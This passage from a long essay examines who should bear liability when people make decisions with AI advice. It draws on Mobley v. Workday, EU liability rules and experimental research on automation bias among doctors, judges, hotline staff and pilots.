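The AI Liability Directive could have filled part of this gap because it would have covered every kind of harm that national law recognised, including violations of fundamental rights. But it excluded cases where the AI only gave advice. Botero Arcila proposed covering every human-AI combination, which would have removed that exclusion.

Liability is meant to do justice to victims and to give those who are well placed to prevent harm an incentive to do so. A person with little control over a system can't prevent much of the harm it contributes to, so making that person pay achieves little and may be unfair. Botero Arcila wanted courts to be able to order evidence about any opaque and complex system, even one that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. Another suggestion was to extend the same procedural help to other laws that protect fundamental rights.

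Under the amended directive, the refused applicant could have asked a court to order the vendor to disclose how its screen handled scores that depended on one debt. But even with the directive's presumptions, the applicant would have had to prove that the output led to the refusal, and the officer might have testified that the unpaid debt alone was reason enough to refuse.

Botero Arcila's proposal would therefore have given the applicant a way to sue the vendor, but it would not have solved the hardest problem of proof. The proposal covers every human-AI combination, including harmless tools, but this breadth seems acceptable because a claimant would still have to prove fault and damage before a tool's maker paid anything.

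### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a discrimination lawsuit has gone further against a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and got none of them. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after applying. He sued Workday rather than the employers. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

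The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, let the disparate impact claims against Workday proceed on that basis. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional employer's function of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

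Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. The employers lack the intent needed for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor isn't covered either, apparently nobody is liable.

Workday won on two other points. Lin held that the company was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it found candidates for employers. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting intent. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

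The next ruling is more relevant to decisions that a person signs off on. Mobley wanted to notify other applicants over 40 that they could join his age claim. Workday objected that its software did not recommend anyone and that employers made the choices. In May, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rejected this objection for the time being. Lin wrote that even if the software could not reject people automatically, it could still play a part in the decision, and an applicant it scored "low" might have been denied a recommendation. A recruiter's involvement therefore didn't defeat the claim. But if an employer alone chose the criteria, Workday would be in the same position as the spreadsheet company.

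Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue in the case, and that notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from its possible victims.

Workday has since lost several more rulings. In January 2026 it argued that federal age discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive noted that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June Lin had also allowed claims under California law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held that an agent is directly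 liable under that law for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not first show that Workday's customers are liable.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley, but the federal government has since retreated. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the guidance the brief cited later disappeared, and that President Donald Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact theory. Enforcement against vendors now depends largely on private lawsuits such as Mobley's.

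The plaintiffs want to represent much larger classes, and the court will hear the matter in March 2027, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have already joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the new classes, which also cover race, sex and disability, and asked Judge Lin to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

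Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The challenge is reasonable, but this comparison could miss a large effect. Suppose employers without the feature reject 95 of every 100 applicants and employers with it reject 97. Both groups would reject an individual applicant almost every time, even though the feature cut the chance of getting through by 40%. Data on thousands of applications could reveal such a difference, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages.

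### "Decision support only"

A vendor can also limit its liability by contract. Suppose the contract makes the invented bank responsible for all lending decisions and caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or £60,000. If the bank had to pay £180,000 to the 200 people it wrongly refused in a year, it could recover at most a third from the vendor, even if the screen had caused every error. The cap would not bind the applicants, who never signed the contract, but they would need their own legal claim against the vendor. The new EU directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to victims for the harms it covers.

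Makers of general-purpose AI can go further and prohibit the risky use. In its December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI prohibited them from using output about a person to make decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as credit or employment decisions. The terms also capped the company's liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was higher. A caseworker who pasted a claimant's file into OpenAI's chatbot to get a recommendation would have breached the terms, and OpenAI could have responded to any complaint by saying that it never offered the product for that purpose.

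Describing a product as "decision support" can also have legal benefits. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend them to rely primarily on the software. The condition is sensible, but a busy doctor may rely on the software anyway. European regulators may be stricter about such labels. Bauer reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act would keep a system in the high-risk class if the person added to it can't in fact overturn its output.

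Long supply chains make the problem worse because the company that knows about a fault may be unable to fix it. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer enables and configures them. In the loan case, the vendor can change the screen but may be unable to retrain the developer's model, and the bank can do neither.

EU law partly addresses this. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 25 will require providers and many of their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the product liability directive, a victim can claim full compensation from either the maker of a defective component or the maker of the finished product, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. Neither rule directly helps the refused applicant.

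Contracts can also make vendors take more responsibility. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, analyses a vendor's promise to pay if an AI-assisted service fails. The promise covers the customer's loss on average only if the payment is at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the loss and *θ* is the chance that the customer can prove the failure. If the bank owes £900 for each wrongful refusal and can prove the vendor's failure in 60% of cases, the vendor must promise at least £1,500 per proven case.

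Such promises can be hard to obtain or enforce. English courts won't enforce a payment for breach that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest, and American courts tie such payments more closely to the loss. The vendor must also be able to pay, and Bauer notes that some insurers began excluding generative AI in January 2026. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to demand a promise.

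### The vendors' case

Vendors say they can't see or control what customers do with their products. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" being challenged. It can't tell whether a recruiter read an application closely or rejected everyone with a low score. The loan vendor likewise didn't set the bank's cut-off or the six minutes per file. If vendors had to pay for every bad decision, careful customers would pay higher prices because of careless ones.

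Some of the vendor's ignorance comes from its contracts. Workday's customer agreements prohibit it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order. That restriction protects applicants' privacy, so it would be unfair to call it a mere excuse. But a vendor could collect anonymous figures on how long users spend on a screen and how often they disagree with a recommendation. If loan officers accepted 99% of recommended refusals within ten seconds, the vendor would have good reason to doubt that its product was merely supporting their decisions. Employees might reasonably object if their employers could use these figures to monitor them.

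A vendor can also be at fault for a bad design without seeing individual decisions. A car manufacturer must fit brakes that work even though it doesn't know who will be driving. The vendor in the loan case could have known from its own tests that some scores depended on a single entry, and could have added a warning without knowing anything about the applicant or the bank.

Vendors have a stronger defence on causation. If the officer would have refused the loan even with a warning on the screen, the missing warning did not cause the applicant's loss. Large groups of claimants can try to overcome this defence with statistics, as Mobley's lawyers must, but one applicant with a £900 loss cannot. It would probably be better for that applicant to claim from the bank, and for the bank to recover from the vendor when the fault is common to all customers. Legislators would then need to stop vendors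 from capping their liability for known faults, or the bank would have to pay for losses caused by a screen it could not change.

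## Does the human decision-maker control the decision?

The loan officer in the invented case had the authority to overrule the recommendation, but control also requires the ability to notice that a recommendation is wrong. People who would hold the officer accountable tend to assume that an attentive professional usually notices, while those who would hold the bank or the vendor accountable tend to assume that most professionals don't. On the second view, it is unfair to punish officers for failing at a task few could manage. Researchers can test these assumptions by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

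### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about algorithms in hiring, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as the officer did by refusing the loan. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it, as an officer would by approving an application with forged payslips when the screen shows no warning.

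Psychologists call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes it as ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. In some of the experiments the paper reviews, people overrode highly reliable predictions or knowingly gave up accuracy to gain some control over the result.

The same working conditions can lead people to rely on AI too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that time pressure increases over-reliance, presumably because accepting a recommendation is faster than checking it. But a hurried doctor may skip three pages of good advice from a chatbot. An officer with a heavy workload, say 70 files, may accept every recommendation, or may learn to click past warnings if they appear on half the files.

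Rare errors encourage automation bias because nearly every check confirms that the system was right, so checking starts to seem like a waste of time. People who repeatedly see a system make the same mistake rely on it less, even when it is right. Whether people see the recommendation before or after reaching their own answer probably matters too. Those who see it first may look mainly for evidence that supports it, while those who have already written down an answer may defend it against better advice.

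### Experiments before language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most loan officers do.

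The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time in two different tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their corrections made the AI's answers worse overall. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people are best at supervising an AI in tasks they already do well without it.

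In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied individual errors by having 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examine 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI advice and once without, at least two weeks apart. Advice raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 diagnoses, it corrected 833 mistakes and caused 132. Bauer cites the study's finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI, but that percentage is high partly because the AI had removed most of the other errors. When the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly without it, the clinician followed it about a quarter of the time.

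The researchers then interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. People can therefore sincerely misjudge how much advice influenced them. This gives courts reason to put less weight on assurances like the one in *Loomis*, where the judge said the risk score had not changed the sentence.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7%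 and 19.8%.

Preparation may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Wang's team had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis, and told them not to rely on it completely. By contrast, the radiologists' early experience suggested that their AI was never wrong. Rating a mammogram on a scale of suspicion may also leave more room for doubt than deciding whether a ligament is torn.

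### Doctors with language models

The first trials with language models mostly found that doctors used them too little. In a 2024 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did very well alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after their own, but they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

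*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors would catch errors in AI recommendations. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

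Physicians who received sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice on three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from those three cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on them on average. Twenty hours of training evidently did not protect physicians from the flawed advice. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

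In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. The physicians therefore did much more than approve the AI's answers, though they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it.

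Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the result counts against expecting citations to make checking reliable, since these physicians did look at the evidence and it sometimes led them to the wrong answer.

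Decision-makers can also fail to use good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American generalist physicians write treatment plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out sound recommendations that GPT-5.4 had shown them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' original plans or GPT-5.4's.

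Doctors thus relied too much on language models in some trials and too little in others. They lacked a reliable way to tell which recommendations to trust. Most of the physicians Chanda studied resisted bad advice, which defenders of personal accountability can cite. But a person who gives up a correct answer a third of the time has only partial control over the decision, and it would be harsh to treat every such lapse as carelessness.

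### Do explanations and warnings help?

Baum and colleagues proposed that systems should give reasons for their advice so that the person deciding could judge it. Experimental support for this is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

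An explanation that supports the AI's answer may affect the decision differently from one that shows where the answer might be wrong. Telling a loan officer that one debt largely determined the score would alert the officer to a possible weakness, whereas explaining why unpaid debts predict default would only give the officer another reason to refuse. Few of these experiments test the two kinds of explanation separately, so it is too early to conclude that explanations never help.

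Warnings tied to particular cases have shown some promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings produced by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

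The screen changed how well equally trained people caught errors, which supports the case for sharing liability with vendors. But the method works only if the checking models don't repeat the mistake. If all three made the same error, the light would be green and the physician would probably look less closely than before.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

The best evidence for human control comes from a fault in a child-welfare tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its hotline staff a tool that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Staff decided whether to send someone to investigate. If the tool estimated a very high risk that a child would end up in care, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated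 some of its inputs and sometimes shown staff the wrong score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Staff investigated more of the high-scoring cases after the tool was introduced, so they did use it, but they often overruled it. They investigated only 66% of the cases it marked as mandatory, and only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

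Staff were especially good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right. Of the families investigated in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

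De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Staff heard the original call and had time to look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether staff who have only ever worked with a score would do as well. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong, and the study used the recalculated score as its standard, which can itself be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger.

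### Judges and risk scores

Judges also depart from the scores they receive. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This gives some reason to doubt that judges simply approve what the software recommends. But a judge who ignores a score looks the same in the statistics as one who considers it carefully and disagrees.

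A randomised trial can show whether scores improve decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presented what its researchers believed was the first such trial in real criminal cases. The judge received risk assessments for a randomly selected group of defendants and not for the rest. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the two groups were alike on average, so differences between the released defendants in each group show whether the scores helped the judge identify those who would cause trouble.

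A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate, so the judge was right, in general, not to defer to the tool. This result differs from Vaccaro's experiments, where people who were better than the AI usually improved with its help.

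Judges may also correct errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. People rather than software made these errors, but if judges treated risk scores the same way, they would protect some defendants from scores that were too high but not protect the public from scores that were too low.

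### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Participants in experiments with planted errors generally do worse at rejecting bad advice than the hotline staff did in the Allegheny study. One reason is that participants often have little to check the advice against. Physicians with a written case can't examine the patient or order another test, whereas the hotline staff had a caller on the line and a database. Participants also know that nobody will be hurt. Real staff may take more care, or may be more afraid to disagree.

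Errors were also more frequent in some studies than they would be in practice. In the two trials with physicians trained in AI, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, and a working system with that record would not stay in use for long. If rare errors make people less watchful, these trials may underestimate how often busy professionals miss a mistake. The mammogram study may exaggerate the problem, because the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had no long experience of the product.

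A weakness of field studies is that researchers seldom know the right answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted with real consultations. Statistical tests could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had its help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The evidence is weaker than that, because the chatbot could have misled doctors in a few cases without changing the average note, and nobody planted errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

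The organisations that researchers get to study may also be unusually good. De-Arteaga and colleagues praised Allegheny County for disclosing its faulty scores, because most organisations keep such problems quiet. An agency that hides its errors may give its staff less freedom to correct them.

### What an override rate shows

Most organisations don't run experiments, so they may know only how often staff depart from the system's recommendation. An override rate of 2% can mean that the system is excellent or that staff aren't paying attention, and the same is true of the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén's scores.

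NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, tested AI-written summaries of patients' stays on 100 admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of drafts written by physicians. But senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that had begun as AI drafts, so less editing did not mean the AI's drafts were more accurate.

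Planting errors can help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose officers at each of two banks review 10,000 recommendations to refuse a loan and override 200. A recommendation counts as wrong here if it relies on false information, such as a previous tenant's debt attributed to the applicant, and the bank would otherwise have made the loan.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 |
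| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers overrode | 180 | 150 |
| Sound recommendations that officers overrode | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Applicants wrongly refused | 20 | 850 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 90 | 15 |

The banks can calculate the override rate from their own records, but they don't know how many recommendations were wrong. So each bank tests its officers by slipping 100 old files with false debts into their normal work, and withdraws the files before any applicant receives a letter. Bank A's officers catch 90 and Bank B's catch 15.

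Each bank can also use the results to estimate how many real errors there were. Bank B rechecks its 200 overrides and confirms that 150 of them corrected a wrong recommendation. If officers catch 15% of errors, there were about 150 ÷ 0.15, or 1,000, in total. The estimate is rough, because with only 100 planted files the true catch rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, which puts the total between about 650 and 1,700. Even the lowest total would mean that officers missed about 500 errors, which is a serious problem.

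The method works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A bank that planted absurd errors would overestimate how well its officers catch real ones, and officers who knew about the test might be more careful while it lasted. Permanent testing would turn this extra care into an advantage, because officers would see errors often enough to keep looking for them.

High override rates can also be misleading. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The judges controlled the decisions, but their overrides widened the racial gap in detention. A bank should therefore check whether its officers' overrides were correct and whom they helped.

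### When does a person have real control?

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective oversight set out by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own actions, and be motivated to do the job properly. The loan officer could intervene and was perhaps motivated, but had only some of the knowledge needed to recognise a problem. Someone on the seventieth file of the day may also be too tired to be in control of their own actions.

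*Beyond Automation*, a 2026 article on medical responsibility, stresses practical conditions such as time, authority and independence. Time was short in Faas and colleagues' workshops, where experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or concentrated on borderline cases. An employer may therefore get better oversight by having officers examine one file in five thoroughly than by having them rush through all of them.

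Planted errors are also a fair way to judge an individual officer. If 90% of officers catch a false debt given six minutes and the same screen, an officer who misses one was probably careless.

Bauer argues that people become less able to override a system when the system is good. They get less practice at finding errors, and the errors that remain are often harder to see. Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the severe errors in AI medical advice were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up appointment. A doctor can check a recommendation on the screen, but has to know the field well to notice a missing one.

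A better system can reduce harm even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. In Vaccaro's results, people helped by a superior AI did 0.74 standard deviations better than unaided people, more than the average gain across all the experiments. Wilson and colleagues infer from the same results that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the losses Vaccaro measured were relative to the AI working alone. Suppose a lender replaces a system that is wrong in 10% of cases with one that is wrong in 2%, and the share of errors that officers catch falls from half to a fifth. Out of 10,000 applicants, the number who suffer from an uncorrected error drops from 500 to 160, but each of those 160 has a weaker case for blaming the officer, because few officers would have caught the mistake.

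People keep the most control where they have information the system lacks. The hotline staff had heard the call, and the loan officer had the letter. Even a more accurate model of credit files could not have shown that the debt belonged to a previous tenant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work along these lines, with the AI doing only the parts it does better, but just three of the experiments they reviewed had tried it. This division may also need to change often. If the vendor's next product also reads applicants' letters, the officer will need another source to check it against, such as the credit bureau, and enough time to call.

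## Does personal liability improve decisions?

If the loan officer had to pay part of the £900 the refused applicant lost, the officer might read attached letters more carefully, as people who favour personal liability expect. But the officer might instead consider which decision would be easier to defend. An officer who refuses on the system's advice can tell a court that the bank approved the system and that the estimate was well above the cut-off. An officer who overrides the system and lends to someone who defaults has cost the bank £6,000 and has no such defence. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses a bank employee as an example of someone who decides with AI advice, and notes that people may follow a computer to minimise their own responsibility.

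Personal liability could plausibly lead people to check the AI's advice or to agree with it. Which reaction is more common probably depends on whether checking gives them a better defence than agreeing. Most experiments have tested a milder form of accountability than liability, in which people have to justify their decision to a researcher afterwards.

### Experiments with students and pilots

The early research concerned aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students who had the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On average they still missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2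 for students without the aid, and they obeyed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make when using automated aids. It did when participants expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect from making professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator, perhaps because professionals already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling made them careful.

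Later results are also mixed. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. In a thesis, Wilkins counts this study among those in which accountability improved performance, but remarks that surprisingly little research exists on accountability in work with automation. In a more recent experiment with an AI-supported dashboard, people checked more when told that the system made errors, but not when reminded of their responsibility.

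The effect of accountability may also depend on what people must answer for. Psychologists have often found that people decide worse when they must answer for results than when they must answer for their reasoning, perhaps because they become anxious. Yet in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning. Liability resembles accountability for results, because a careless decision leads to a lawsuit only if it turns out badly. But the tournament's finding may not apply to decisions such as lending, because a loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, while forecasters find out whether they were right.

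The students in Skitka's research also had gauges that they knew to be accurate, so checking them was the best way both to be right and to justify themselves. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI system has no comparable way to check which of them is right.

### Responsibility for a drone crash

Liability might also work by making people feel that an outcome is their own doing. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel this way. They analysed results from 274 people, recruited online, who watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. The screen listed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could select all six, or only four, two or one because a simulated AI system had greyed out the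 others as unsafe. The correct action was available in every video except the last, in which every action led to a crash.

Participants who could select only one action decided faster and more accurately than the others. This was almost inevitable, since they could go wrong only by rejecting the correct action or running out of time. They also felt less responsible for the crash, and felt that they had done less to cause it and knew less about it. Two choices were enough to preserve the sense of responsibility, which didn't differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six choices. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between these groups either, although a random guess is far more likely to be right with two choices than with six.

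The participants with one action did not shift the blame to the developer, whom all four groups considered about equally responsible. The experiment therefore produced a small responsibility gap, at least in how people felt.

A loan officer who can approve or refuse has two choices, so the result suggests that officers could still feel responsible even when software has steered them. An employer could exploit this by leaving staff a second option that nobody could sensibly choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say it would be unreasonable to hold a person morally responsible if the AI left only one suitable action and one unsuitable one.

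Faas and colleagues measured how responsible participants felt but did not vary the legal consequences, so their results can't show whether the threat of being sued would have made anyone more accurate. The participants were also lay people who faced no penalty for a crash, and the drone was simulated.

### What mock jurors hold against doctors

Legal scholars have warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following AI advice, because the law favours standard care and AI may recommend something else. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with American adults. Each participant read one version of a scenario about a patient with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor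 either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The doctor's choice harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating implying a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint themselves, so the German sample included 248 physicians who played that role.

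| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

A doctor who rejects the standard dose when the AI recommends it departs from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so the low ratings in the second row have two causes. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had recommended the other dose. Doctors who gave the non-standard dose scored 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if it had not. The AI's agreement therefore raised the rating by about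 1.2 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only about 0.7.

By 2023, the AI's support added only about 0.4 points among American adults. They may have become more familiar with AI's mistakes, but two samples are too few to establish a trend. Among German physicians, the AI's support added about 0.2 points for the standard dose and nearly 0.8 for the non-standard one. Court-appointed experts might therefore protect a doctor who follows unorthodox AI advice better than lay people would, though with only 248 physicians the difference could be due to chance.

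In a second line of research, participants decided whether a radiologist was liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it, although the radiologist's mistake was the same each time.

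Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong. According to Bernstein, people who know that AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

The same research group published a follow-up in March 2026, in which the AI always flagged the bleeding and the radiologist always missed it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so. The second reading did not help the patient, but it made the radiologist look more careful. AJMC's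 *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the researchers did not test cases where the AI misses the bleeding.

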